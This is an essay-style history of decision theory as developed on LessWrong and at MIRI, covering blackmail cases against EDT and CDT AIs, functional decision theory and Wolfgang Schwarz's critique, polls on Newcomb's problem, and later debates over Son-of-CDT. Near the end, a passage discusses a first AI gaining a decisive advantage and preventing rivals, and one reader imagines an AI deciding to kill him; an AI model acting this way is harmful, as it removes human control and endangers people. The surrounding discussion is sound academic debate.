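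The example against EDT is a kind of blackmail. The AI thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends the AI a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. Otherwise the researcher sends nothing. The message explains all this. An EDT agent reasons that paying would mean there was no scandal, so it pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. But paying cannot affect whether the scandal happened. An agent that pays loses $100 million 99.6 percent of the time and $150 million the rest of the time, about $100.2 million on average. An agent that refuses loses $150 million only when there is a scandal, which averages $0.6 million.

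A CDT agent refuses, but it fails in a second example. The researcher has a computer virus that would cost each side at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once he has released it, paying is cheaper, so a CDT agent pays. He can predict this, so he releases the virus. He would not have released it against an agent that was sure to refuse.

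Soares and Fallenstein argued that an imperfect predictor is enough to create such cases. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. When the opponent matches the agent's choice 90 percent of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2. They pointed out that an AI's programmers, who know how it works, might well predict it that accurately. Programmers are more believable predictors than Omega, though an AI would presumably become harder for them to predict as it surpassed them.

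They also complained that nobody had fully specified CDT. Its causal graphs treat the agent's action as a single node, but a real machine consists of transistors, and some of its calculations might make it overheat. The later survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) generalises this point to agents that have to reason about themselves as physical systems made of parts.

### Why the AI might not repair itself

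Dai had hoped that an AI could come up with a better decision theory by itself, and a CDT agent does have a reason to rewrite its code before it meets a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein replied with a third blackmail case, in which the researcher obtains a copy of the AI's original code. The AI can then rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, but he uses the copy to predict whether the AI will rewrite itself to refuse blackmail.

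The AI would do best to rewrite itself so that it refused to pay. The blackmailer would foresee this from its original code and not release the virus. But a CDT agent regards the behaviour of the blackmailer's copy as causally independent of its own. It reasons that if the copy leads him to expect payment, he will release the virus whatever the AI does now, and being able to pay will reduce its loss from $150 million to $100 million. So it leaves its code unchanged. If it is certain that the copy would reason this way, it would even pay $49 million to stop somebody from fixing the fault.

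A CDT program would rewrite itself into a hybrid that one-boxes only for predictors that examine it after the rewrite, and the case is a concrete example of that hybrid's limits. It is also the paper's best answer to people who would let the AI work out decision theory for itself, because it shows that an AI might not choose the repair its makers would choose for it. It does not show how often anyone would be able to exploit the fault.

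Soares and Fallenstein proposed Dai's theory as the remedy and divided it into two ideas. One is policy selection, which means choosing a complete plan before looking at the input, as in UDT1.1. An agent that does this refuses to pay the researcher, because if its policy is to refuse, the researcher never releases the virus. They noted that philosophers had made similar proposals, including David Gauthier in 1994 and Christopher Meacham in 2010. But an agent that selects policies and still works out their effects causally would give in to the blackmailer who holds its original code.

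It therefore also needs logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow if a computation had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein described two ways to define them. The first extends causal graphs, much as Yudkowsky had done. But nobody knew how an AI could recognise its own algorithm written in another programming language, or how to draw the graph for an opponent who chooses using a rough model of the agent.

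The other way uses proofs. The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to one of them. In the third blackmail case, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million or losing $150 million. The algorithm refuses to pay because it can prove that refusing leads to losing nothing, since the researcher's copy would also refuse. It cannot prove this for paying.

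The algorithm can still fail when it evaluates a program other than itself. Suppose the options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm has to find the best option for a program whose code simply outputs Low. The algorithm can prove that this program never outputs Med. The statement "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3" is then vacuously true, so the algorithm may recommend Med. Slepnev had warned in 2010 that his method would fail miserably if one agent used it to reason about another. The problem disappears when the algorithm evaluates itself. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, so it cannot prove this. But that doesn't explain how to work out what would happen if the other program chose High. Soares and Fallenstein asked whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent.

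They considered what to do if people could build superhuman AI before anyone had solved these problems. One possibility was to have the AI work out which decision theory people would have wanted with more time to think. They did not rule this out, but argued that people would first have to trust the AI to make that decision well.

The published case therefore kept most of what Dai, Yudkowsky and Slepnev had worked out on LessWrong, including Slepnev's game in which a person gets $9 because a superior predictor settles for $1. It left out the parallel universes and forgetful observers that had drawn Dai to the subject. By then decision theory was only one part of the institute's plans. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* also has sections on designing agents that tolerate errors and on specifying what an AI should value.

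### Functional decision theory and its referee

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented the theory to philosophers as functional decision theory (FDT). Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher and decision theorist, refereed their paper for a journal. He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the paper had already been revised once, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz then published his objections, which he does not normally do, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He said he wanted to explain why the theory was having a hard time in academic philosophy and why he thought it was wrong.

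As Schwarz describes it, a follower of FDT asks what would happen if FDT recommended an act, rather than what would happen if she chose it. If the boxes are transparent, she therefore takes only the large one, even when she sees $1,000,000 in it, as a UDT agent does.

Schwarz imagined someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never face that situation again. Functional decision theory tells her to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thought such advice was insane. He answered that she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of her options. He granted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises.

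A defender replied in 2022 that an agent following FDT would pay if the demand was small enough and the blackmailer sometimes made mistakes. Suppose that the demand is $1 and ruin is as bad as losing $100,000. Someone who would pay faces blackmail with probability p and someone who would refuse faces it with probability r, so the two policies cost p and 100,000r dollars on average. Refusing is better only if r is less than a hundred-thousandth of p. Under FDT, most people in anything like this position should therefore pay. The calculation makes the theory look less reckless, but the disagreement remains because Schwarz needed only one possible case in which an agent following FDT would refuse, and a reliable enough predictor provides one.

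Schwarz's technical objections concern the gap that Yudkowsky had called the singularity at the heart of decision theory. FDT requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Yudkowsky and Soares said the main open question was how to do this. Schwarz pointed out that when mathematicians suppose something false, they accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities might also violate the laws of probability. And if she supposes a different output for one problem, it is unclear whether she may hold fixed FDT's recommendations for others. If not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

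Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares had not asked the agent to suppose only that she is the kind of agent who chooses the act, which is at least possible, since such agents could exist. He also complained that the paper left out two earlier proposals close to FDT, one by Gauthier and one by Justin Fisher, and misdescribed the rival theories. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that under CDT the agent imagines acting differently while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz replied that a causal decision theorist who imagines taking one box can also imagine that her decision function outputs one-boxing.

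Schwarz proposed getting the benefits that FDT promises, such as cooperation and resistance to blackmail, by changing what agents care about. A prisoner who cares enough about her twin will stay silent, and a proud man would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer. Schwarz said that to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thought that problem practically never arises. In the same year, alignment researchers were debating whether an AI that followed CDT would be safe.

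In November 2022 a comment about aircraft autopilots led Schwarz to a more realistic case. Three pilots with the same information vote on whether to fly on or divert, and the majority decides. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have impaired one of them, in which case it would be better to divert. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and a disagreement suggests that one of them is impaired. CDT therefore seems to imply that each pilot should vote to divert, so the plane never reaches its destination. EDT implies that they should vote to fly on, which is plainly the sensible choice. Schwarz found this perplexing and conceded that it seemed to be a Newcomb-type problem that would be fairly easy to set up.

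### Judging theories by success

Yudkowsky and Soares defended FDT mainly by its results. They claimed that it does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. A problem is fair, in their sense, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do in that problem. This definition excludes problems in which a predictor punishes people for the theory they follow, as did the restriction that LessWrong readers had placed on "rationalists should win" in 2010.

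Schwarz replied that the answer depends on what one compares. Among people who can already see the million, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. FDT comes out ahead if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets to see a million. He agreed that an engineer who wanted an agent to collect as much as possible over its lifetime should count this. But he did not think this showed which act was rational, and he thought the definition of a fair problem favoured FDT. A causal decision theorist would say that Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, since the outcome also depends on the contents of the box, which the agent can't control.

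Schwarz also described a case where he thought FDT agents do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So under FDT he has children, and his life is worse than a CDT follower's. One defender objected that the father's choice could not have been the same, because the father's own existence did not depend on it. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe the choices were the same. He added that he would have to see FDT properly applied to the case. Neither of them could settle the dispute, because there was no agreed method for deciding which computations depend on which.

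Another reader had argued in 2019 that the cases in which FDT loses are impossible with a perfect predictor, because a blackmailer who never errs would not approach someone certain to refuse. With an imperfect predictor, the reader argued, such cases are merely rare. Schwarz said he had meant imperfect predictors all along. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to test a theory on a wide range of problems without asking how people came to face them. He thought selfish CDT agents generally did better on that test, though he admitted he could not prove it was the right test.

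In October 2022 a defender of FDT compared the thought experiments to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. One would write the theory and the problem as code, use the theory to choose a strategy, and see whether any other strategy scored higher. The defender argued that the problems didn't need to be realistic, because a theory that passed every test should also do better in ordinary situations. The defender also claimed that only FDT passed them all, and that giving an agent pride or sympathy to make up for a faulty theory would mean giving up on a provably correct AI.

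Schwarz replied that FDT was still only a sketch, while CDT and EDT had precise formulations. He also said that someone would still have to decide what counted as passing a test. By his own standard, FDT failed every test in his post. He added that the hubris with which people usually defended FDT was another reason it had made so little headway among philosophers.

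## The polls: how the community's answer differed from the philosophers'

In LessWrong's 2012 reader survey, those who took a side on Newcomb's problem favoured taking one box by more than nine to one. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, those who took a side favoured taking both boxes by about three to two, and specialists in decision theory favoured it by more than two to one.

### The figures

The philosophers' answers come from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, which polled the profession in November 2009 and again in autumn 2020. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reported on the first poll, which asked 30 questions. The full question in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents could accept an answer or lean toward it. The question didn't say how much money was at stake or how reliable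 the predictor was, so only people who already knew the problem could answer it.

The June 2013 LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* compared the 2009 results with the blog's own. The table also includes the 2020 results.

| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Neither | One-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% | 65% | 53% |
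| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% | 47% | 40% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% | 13% | 30% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% | 32% | 90% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 31% | 44% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | about 6% | 22% |

"Neither" covers several different answers. More than half of the undergraduates said they were not familiar enough with the issue. On LessWrong, 240 people left the question blank, 86 said they did not understand it and 53 were unsure. The 2020 figures leave out people who skipped the question or did not know the problem (714 among philosophers as a whole), which makes both camps look larger than in 2009.

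The 2020 poll also reached many more departments. A later LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, gives separate figures for departments like those in the first poll. At those departments, 28 percent of 470 philosophers chose one box and 43 percent chose two. One-boxers made up about 39 percent of those who picked either option, almost the same share as eleven years earlier.

None of these samples was random. Only 23 percent of the philosophers whom PhilPapers invited in 2020 completed the survey, and the LessWrong survey counted any readers who chose to fill it in. The percentages could therefore be inaccurate for philosophers or LessWrong readers in general. But the gap between the two groups is too large to be explained by who replied to a particular question. Even if all 379 LessWrong respondents who chose neither answer were counted as two-boxers, one-boxers would still have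 61 percent. The 2009 sample of specialists was very small, with a split of 19 to 8 among those who chose an answer, but the larger group of specialists in 2020 leaned further the same way.

In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who studied decision theory at the Foundational Research Institute, collected all the polls on the problem they could find. According to *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong post about their work, professional philosophers tended to prefer two boxes and most other groups one. The largest polls were closest to an even split. Two of LessWrong's annual surveys and some polls of people who seemed to resemble its readers had very large majorities for one box. It was unclear from the post whether LessWrong had influenced those people or whether people like them prefer one box anyway.

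### What people say before they study the problem

Nozick's 1969 paper gives little support to the idea that LessWrong's readers simply kept the answer most people start with. In a passage quoted in *Newcomb's problem*, he reported that his friends and students divided almost evenly, and that nearly all of them found the answer obvious and thought the other half were being silly.

Later samples leaned toward one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new experiments and reviews the older evidence. Of 652 Scientific American readers who wrote in after reading arguments for both sides, 483 (74 percent) would take one box, slightly more than the 2.5 to one ratio given in Gardner's column. In a controlled study in 1979, 17 of 19 participants took one box. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that 65 percent of 40 people took one box. They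 used a computer program as the predictor to make clear that choices could not affect the past.

The new experiments presented a game show based on Joyce's version of the problem, in which the agent takes or refuses $1,000. The predictor was a machine that had made two million predictions without a mistake. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (85 percent) refused the $1,000, which amounts to one-boxing. In the second, only 31 of 92 (34 percent) did.

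The second version differed from the first in three ways. It added that the machine collects its information before the show, and it drew participants from a different recruitment website. It also tested people's understanding with four questions instead of two, so that they had to consider what would happen if the machine was wrong. According to the paper, the extra questions probably mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also ruled out backward causation and still found that a majority took one box. The experiments can't confirm this, because all three changes were made at once and both experiments excluded about 70 percent of the people recruited, mostly for failing checks on attention and understanding.

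If a few sentences can move the majority that far, the problem may have no natural answer for philosophers or bloggers to depart from. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes an Omega that has been right in all 100 of its games, which draws attention to the two outcomes in which the prediction is correct. This description probably inclined readers towards taking one box before Yudkowsky made any argument.

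The experiments also tested whether ordinary two-boxers think like Joyce's Rachel, who takes the $1,000 but would have been glad to learn that she was the refusing type. In the second experiment, most did not. Participants imagined waking up unable to remember their choice, and 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would prefer to learn that they had taken the $1,000. Most two-boxers therefore gave the causal decision theorist's answer without drawing the distinction that Joyce uses to defend it.

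### Persuasion and self-selection

Several commenters on the 2013 post thought LessWrong readers took one box simply because Yudkowsky had told them to. He had argued that rational agents should win, and the commenters thought readers who admired the rest of his writing did not want to be seen to lose. One commenter said he had thought two-boxing was obviously correct until he read LessWrong.

If persuasion explains the result, newcomers to the blog should answer much like other people and change their minds as they read. People who resemble the blog's readers but have never seen it should be much less one-sided. A commenter proposed polling such people as a control group, which would have been a good test. The groups in Oesterheld and Treutlein's collection that resembled LessWrong can't serve as that control group, because nobody knew how many of their members read the blog.

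The 2013 post noted that nearly all the writing about decision theory on LessWrong had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. It suggested that opinion might shift if academic decision theorists argued for two-boxing there, or if members felt less pressure to agree. Readers following a good argument and readers repeating a respected person's opinion would give the same answer in a survey, so the totals cannot distinguish them.

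People who already preferred one box may also have been more likely to join or stay. One commenter had found one-boxing obvious when they met the puzzle elsewhere, and said that LessWrong's approach to probability had "clicked" in the same way. Another compared the site to a philosophy department with a famous defender of some theory. Such a department would unsurprisingly have more supporters of the theory than others do, because her arguments persuade some colleagues, others come because they already agree with her, and a few may just follow her lead.

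Self-selection implies that newcomers should already favour one box, or that two-boxers should leave more often. Separating self-selection from persuasion would require polling people when they join and again later, but the 2012 results give only one total for all respondents.

Someone in the thread also suggested that LessWrong readers favour one box because it is the right answer. Another replied that this explains nothing without a reason why those readers would be better than specialists at finding the right answer, which brings the explanation back to the arguments they had read.

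### Thinking of the chooser as a program

One reader wrote that Newcomb's problem had seemed a contrived trick for punishing CDT until he began to think about AIs that could simulate him accurately. He thought this set LessWrong apart from professional philosophy. If he was right, learning about programs that read or copy one another should make people more likely to take one box.

The 2013 post made a similar guess about new graduate students who read the computer science literature on such programs. But it said they were unlikely to go from favouring two boxes by almost three to one to favouring one box by nine to one, even if they were specialising in decision theory. Neither PhilPapers nor LessWrong had asked people what they had read on the subject, so this remained a guess.

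A defender of TDT made a bolder prediction in the comments. He thought philosophers had been unlucky, because they had a convincing technical theory that recommended two boxes, while the more difficult theory needed to justify one box did not yet exist. He suggested that many might convert once they saw that theory written up well. Soares and Fallenstein's paper appeared the following year, and Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT to philosophers in 2017. In the 2020 poll, 73 percent of specialists at departments like those in the first poll chose two boxes and 23 percent chose one, compared with 61 and 26 percent in 2009. There is no sign of a conversion in these results, though the 2020 figures cover only 22 specialists, some of whom may not have read the new work.

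Several commenters preferred an explanation based on a mechanical view of the mind. One said he had no trouble believing in Omega because he saw himself as predictable and deterministic and thought a person could be copied into a computer. He thought two-boxers regarded consciousness as magical. Another replied that he also considered himself quite predictable and deterministic, but was a two-boxer.

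The philosophers' answers also count against the explanation that a scientific view of the mind is enough to make people take one box. In the 2009 poll, physicalists, who hold that the mind is entirely physical, were more likely than others to take two boxes. Specialists in decision theory were more physicalist than philosophers in general. Atheists were also more likely to take two boxes, though the correlation was weak (0.125 across 655 people), and most theists who had an opinion favoured one box.

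The explanation might still work in a narrower form. Someone can believe that the brain is a machine without thinking of their own choice as the output of a program that may be running in two places. The second idea may come naturally to programmers but seldom occur to most philosophers. Testing this would require a poll comparing programmers with other physicalists who have had similar exposure to LessWrong.

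Commenters had other explanations for why the atheists favoured two-boxing. Some thought it appeals to people proud of being rational, because one-boxing feels like superstition. Others thought it was a way to resist a being with godlike powers, and one commenter explained the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's preference for two boxes as a defence of free will. LessWrong's readers had spent years imagining superhuman machines, so an accurate predictor may not have sounded like a god to them. These explanations are plausible, but it would be easy to invent similar ones for the opposite result.

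### Training in philosophy

Having little training in academic decision theory would explain part of the difference between the community and the philosophers. Among people who took a side in 2009, 53 percent of undergraduates were one-boxers, compared with 40 percent of faculty and 30 percent of specialists. Training may have changed their minds, but people who like causal decision theory may also be more likely to specialise in it. *Newcomb University*, an academic satire, mocks the experts by imagining an institution where only people with the proper training choose the option that hurts them.

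Lack of training cannot explain LessWrong's figure of 90 percent, because undergraduates, who had the least training of the philosophers, were split almost evenly. Something else must have changed the views of LessWrong's readers or brought together people who already favored one answer.

The comments on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* list 17 groups of philosophers in which one-boxing was at least as common as two-boxing. They include communitarians in political philosophy (84 to 67), virtue ethicists (112 to 100), and people who consider the moral argument the strongest one for God (22 to 12). One commenter guessed that such groups have weaker links to analytic philosophy, the tradition in which most academic decision theory developed, and wondered whether virtue ethicists take one box because they ask what kind of person to be. Another suggested that taking the second box is greedy. With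 so many groups to compare, a few would probably have come out this way by chance, and some were tiny, such as philosophers who identified with Marx (8 to 2).

### Hedging and boredom

The 2013 post was meant to test another explanation, that LessWrong readers were allowing for the chance that they had the wrong decision theory. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing by the evidential calculation, while two-boxing is worth $1,000 more by the causal one. Someone who weighs the two theories by how likely each is to be correct should therefore take one box even if she is nearly certain that the causal theory is right, as long as she gives the evidential theory more than about a 0.1 percent chance.

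If most readers had reasoned this way, many should have been unsure which act was rational. The post's author polled LessWrong and found that a majority of respondents were at least 99 percent confident in one-boxing, and 77 percent were at least 80 percent confident. The poll was a weak test, as the author said, but it suggests that most respondents were not hedging.

A few people did seem to respond to the size of the prize. One commenter said that the problem bored him and that he would take one box because he would not risk a million dollars for an extra thousand. Another asked himself what he would do if the opaque box held only $1,500 and Omega had been right 999 times out of 1,000. He first said he would take both boxes, then changed his mind. The expected payoffs are $1,498.50 for one box and $1,001.50 for two.

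Persuasion and self-selection fit the polls best, because they are the only explanations here that predict such a lopsided majority. But they explain only why readers chose one box, not why the community spent years on the puzzle.

### Why the puzzle spread

Newcomb's problem is easy to pass on because it takes about a minute to state, needs no mathematics, and has two possible answers. Two-thirds of the LessWrong respondents chose an answer, whereas many professional philosophers did not know the problem well enough to choose one. Commenters could also invent a new version in a few lines and have others calculate the results, much as readers had done with Yudkowsky's early posts.

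One reader of the 2013 post used this method to argue that no decision theory can be best in every problem. In his example, Omega first tests how an agent behaves, then offers it a choice between $1 and a second sum. The second sum is $2 if the agent behaved like the best possible decision-maker and $100 if it did not, so the best decision-maker does worse than its rivals. Another reader, who had been trying to define a fair problem, replied that this example should not count because the payoff depends on an unrelated test.

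Members also looked for the problem in their own lives. In "Newcomb's problem happened to me", posted on 26 March 2010, the predictor is a woman called Kate. She will marry Joe only if he sincerely promises never to leave her, and she has a good chance of noticing if he does not mean it. If Joe intends to leave if the marriage makes him unhappy, he cannot promise sincerely, so she is less likely to marry him. The case is closer to Parfit's Hitchhiker than to Newcomb's original problem, and the decision theories disagree only if Joe is unhappily married and has to decide whether to keep his promise.

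"You're in Newcomb's Box", posted on 5 February 2011, asks readers to imagine that a god created only the people he expected to take one box. It then compares the god with evolution, which also made people according to how they were likely to behave. The comparison puts everyone in a version of Newcomb's problem, but evolution does not examine how anyone will deliberate. It favours genes that lead to certain behaviour, so it seems more like the smoking lesion than like Omega.

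Another reader said that a rock-paper-scissors program on the New York Times website had helped convince him to take one box. It had predicted about two-thirds of his moves, and he began to win only when he chose them with a kind of hashing algorithm. Others who tried it did better, including one who won 27 rounds, lost 22 and tied 21. The program shows that a simple machine can predict some people fairly well, but rock-paper-scissors players want to be unpredictable, whereas a one-boxer wants Omega to predict her correctly.

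Some writers deny that any of these everyday cases is Newcomb's problem. In *Against Newcomb*, thiagovscoelho (2025) argues that the best interpretation of the puzzle makes it irrelevant to real life, and that interpreting it to parallel real life makes it no longer a decision problem. This is a reasonable objection to calling the everyday cases Newcomb's problem, but it matters less to someone who wants a theory for dealing with people who can read intentions.

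Some members never saw why the puzzle deserved so much attention. One called it boring and said that everything depended on one's model of the situation and prior beliefs. He thought he would need a great deal of evidence to give up his ordinary ideas about causation, and complained that people at LessWrong were "terribly enamored of these recursive ill posed problems". Another, who shared the suspicion that the problem might be unfair and had learned more from discussions of AIs that exchange source code, asked why preparing for such problems was a priority. Someone replied that he might not expect to meet Omega but could expect to meet prisoner's dilemmas, in which CDT recommends defecting.

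## 2018 to 2026: participants dispute why decision theory came first

By 2018 MIRI had published papers, a research agenda and a new name for its theory, but people who followed its work were still asking why MIRI had made decision theory a priority. Those who answered over the next eight years gave different reasons. Some described what the institute had wanted at the start, while others defended the research as it stood when they wrote, and they sometimes mixed the two.

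### Clearing up confusion

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI studied the subject because a cluster of confusing issues, such as counterfactuals and coordination, pointed to holes in the best current understanding of good reasoning. He denied that it was trying to make sure that future AIs would be "decision-theoretic". As an analogy, he suggested that people might manage to build a machine that reasons with probabilities without understanding probability theory, but they would have trouble telling which designs were promising.

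He made the point more strongly on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he wrote that the main reason had never been a fear that people would wrongly believe in CDT and build it into an AI. MIRI did not mind if an AI reasoned correctly by accident, as long as it was safe and people could still see what made it safe. He was troubled that CDT and EDT both give strange and inconsistent advice, which suggested that researchers had misunderstood something basic about decisions.

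"Never" is too strong for the early years, because in January 2008 Yudkowsky told Hanson that he had to build an AI out of his theory, and the institute still planned to write a seed AI itself. Bensinger's account fits Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 paper much better. They wanted a definition of good decisions so that people could understand why an AI's method of choosing worked.

A critic who debated this with Bensinger doubted that academic decision theory would help. Philosophers who defend CDT usually mean it as a standard for judging which acts are rational, not a procedure for a machine to follow. They can accept the standard and still want an AI that takes one box, because building such an AI has good consequences. The critic also thought that finding the correct standard would reveal little about how decision-making works, just as learning that utilitarianism is true would not teach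 anyone much computer science. Bensinger countered that writing theories out as algorithms had already clarified what they recommend and helped with related problems such as logical uncertainty.

Dai followed Bensinger's example in 2019 and listed his own purposes:

- To learn about the nature of rationality and of philosophy, including whether people can make real progress in decision theory and how they do it.
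- To understand how an AI might fail because of a flawed decision procedure.
- To make progress on puzzles such as free will, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty.
- To put human rationality on firmer foundations.

He did not expect the research to produce a theory that people could safely program into a superhuman AI, or to show that a particular AI had no flaws in its decision-making. Any theory people devised might have a weakness other agents could exploit. He would therefore rather have a superhuman AI spend its computing power on philosophy, including the search for better decision theories, than on following any one theory.

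One reader asked how anyone could trust an AI to remove its own flaws if nobody could verify that it had none. Dai answered that someone who needs to factor a large number does better to look for a factoring method than to start dividing. Nobody had a formal definition of a flaw in decision theory, so people could never be sure they had found all of an AI's flaws, however long they searched. He guessed that a way of doing philosophy could tolerate more initial mistakes than a decision theory, because a roughly correct method can be used to improve itself. He thought humans plausibly have such a method already but clearly do not have a self-correcting decision theory. Another reader was afraid of what an AI's philosophy would be like, and imagined the AI announcing a theory that would take 25 billion years to explain but required it to kill him.

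Someone else pointed out that many other kinds of research would serve three of Dai's four purposes. Dai agreed that he had not compared decision theory with the alternatives before he took it up, but he found it easier than some other philosophical questions that matter for AI, such as how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or bad experience. A decision theory has to solve many problems at once, so progress is easier to see. He conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years counted against this.

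These purposes explain why Dai kept working on decision theory, but not why the institute put it first. *Desiderata for decision theory* gives a reason to start early. It presents decision theory as a fundamental part of AI design that may take a long serial time to solve, meaning that the steps may have to be done in order, so adding researchers later would not make up for a late start. It also acknowledges that people might first want to find out more definitely whether a mathematical theory of decisions is necessary.

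### The successor that still loses

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, Michael Cohen, who agreed with MIRI on nearly everything else, asked why anyone expected an aligned AI that followed CDT to fail. He thought a superintelligent AI of this kind had a better than 99 percent chance of securing humanity's future. He expected it to stop following CDT before long, but he trusted whatever it chose to become. If he was right, researchers could move from decision theory to problems he thought more urgent, such as giving an AI goals about the world outside it.

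Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He thought the first powerful AI should do one limited task that would stop the next, unaligned AI from destroying the world three months later. A CDT agent could plausibly do that task if it thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely rewrite itself. He argued that without those limits, it would lose nearly everything to an agent that followed logical decision theory (LDT), his name for the family of theories that includes TDT, UDT and FDT.

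He illustrated this with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the LDT agent is the second player and predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent then offers $9.99 and keeps one cent, because a cent is better than nothing.

Cohen asked why the CDT agent could not foresee this and replace itself with a tougher agent before any such opponent existed. Yudkowsky answered that the CDT agent would expect the LDT agent to ignore the replacement and keep refusing. The table shows the first player's winnings for two possible successors, under two assumptions about the opponent.

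| Successor | Opponent demands $9.99 from any successor | Opponent demands only what the successor will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pays whatever the opponent demands | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Never gives up more than $5 | $0 | $5 |

The CDT agent uses the middle column. The LDT agent simulates the CDT agent's reasoning to predict which successor it will build, but the CDT agent does not think its choice controls that simulation. It therefore treats the demand as fixed and builds the successor that pays. An LDT agent in the same position would use the last column, because if it built the stubborn successor, its opponent would have foreseen this. The argument has the same form as Soares and Fallenstein's case of the blackmailer who keeps a copy of an AI's original code.

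People at MIRI used the name Son-of-CDT for the agent that CDT would build. Bensinger described how oddly it might behave in an election where people who think alike do best by coordinating their votes. Suppose a woman becomes a Son-of-CDT agent when she turns 20. She will coordinate with her friends if they think alike because they spent the following summer discussing voting, but not if they think alike because they grew up together and had the same teachers, since those causes came before the change. Bensinger saw no principled reason for the distinction. His critic doubted that she would take account of either kind of similarity, because changing only herself would not cause the others to vote differently. That seems right if her friends can't see that she has changed, whereas an Omega that inspects a program after it has been rewritten can see the change.

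The same difficulty affects attempts to make a successor fair. A LessWrong commenter later described a rule that Yudkowsky had proposed for the player who receives an offer. If offered a share ω below half, the player accepts with probability 1/(2(1 − ω)). The proposer keeps 1 − ω when the player accepts, and so expects exactly half however low the offer is. For an offer of $2 out of $10, the player accepts with probability 5/8, and the proposer expects 5/8 × $8 = $5. A proposer who knows the rule therefore has no reason to make a greedy offer. But a CDT agent that believes the offer will be one cent whatever successor it builds would build one that always accepts, because a successor that follows the rule would accept only about half the time and expect about half a cent.

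Cohen replied that the LDT agent could not define which agents were the CDT agent's "sons". They could not be all agents created after a CDT agent had existed, because at least one human had presumably followed CDT already. He asked whether an LDT agent would also offer a cent to another LDT agent whose human creator was descended from a causal decision theorist. He also argued that if the opponent would treat some kind of new agent fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind. Yudkowsky thought that CDT agents would converge on one algorithm, which others could exploit as easily as CDT itself. Cohen thought Son-of-CDT could be almost anything, depending on which adversaries it expected to meet. Linda Linsefors added that an LDT agent would need to know the successor's history, which the successor could try to hide.

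Cohen's second reply was that the first unbounded AI would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from building anything that could challenge it. Even a more limited AI would secure humanity's future only if it could do the same, and once people knew how to build such an AI, a better decision theory would not help them.

This reply is hard to answer for anyone who shares the institute's early picture of a single AI that quickly outgrows all others, except in cases involving agents the AI could never reach, such as distant civilisations or copies in other universes. A CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate with a twin if its commitment can affect the twin, but not if the twin is too far away for any signal to arrive. People who care what happens in such places therefore have a reason to want a different decision theory. Dai had thought about other universes since the 1990s, but Cohen's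 question was about humanity's survival.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also doubted that LDT gave an agent an advantage over committing in advance to whatever policy it expected to do best. A commenter replied that such a commitment was essentially LDT, and that the essay argued elsewhere that CDT agents might not adopt the policies LDT recommends and would therefore have trouble bargaining. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposed presenting the community's advice as cooperation with one's past self. The recommendations would stay the same but seem less absurd, because nobody would have to accept them as a theory of rational choice. Neither proposal fully addresses Yudkowsky's case, because an agent can keep a promise to its past self only if that self made the promise or would have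 wanted to make it, and a past self that followed CDT would have wanted to pay.

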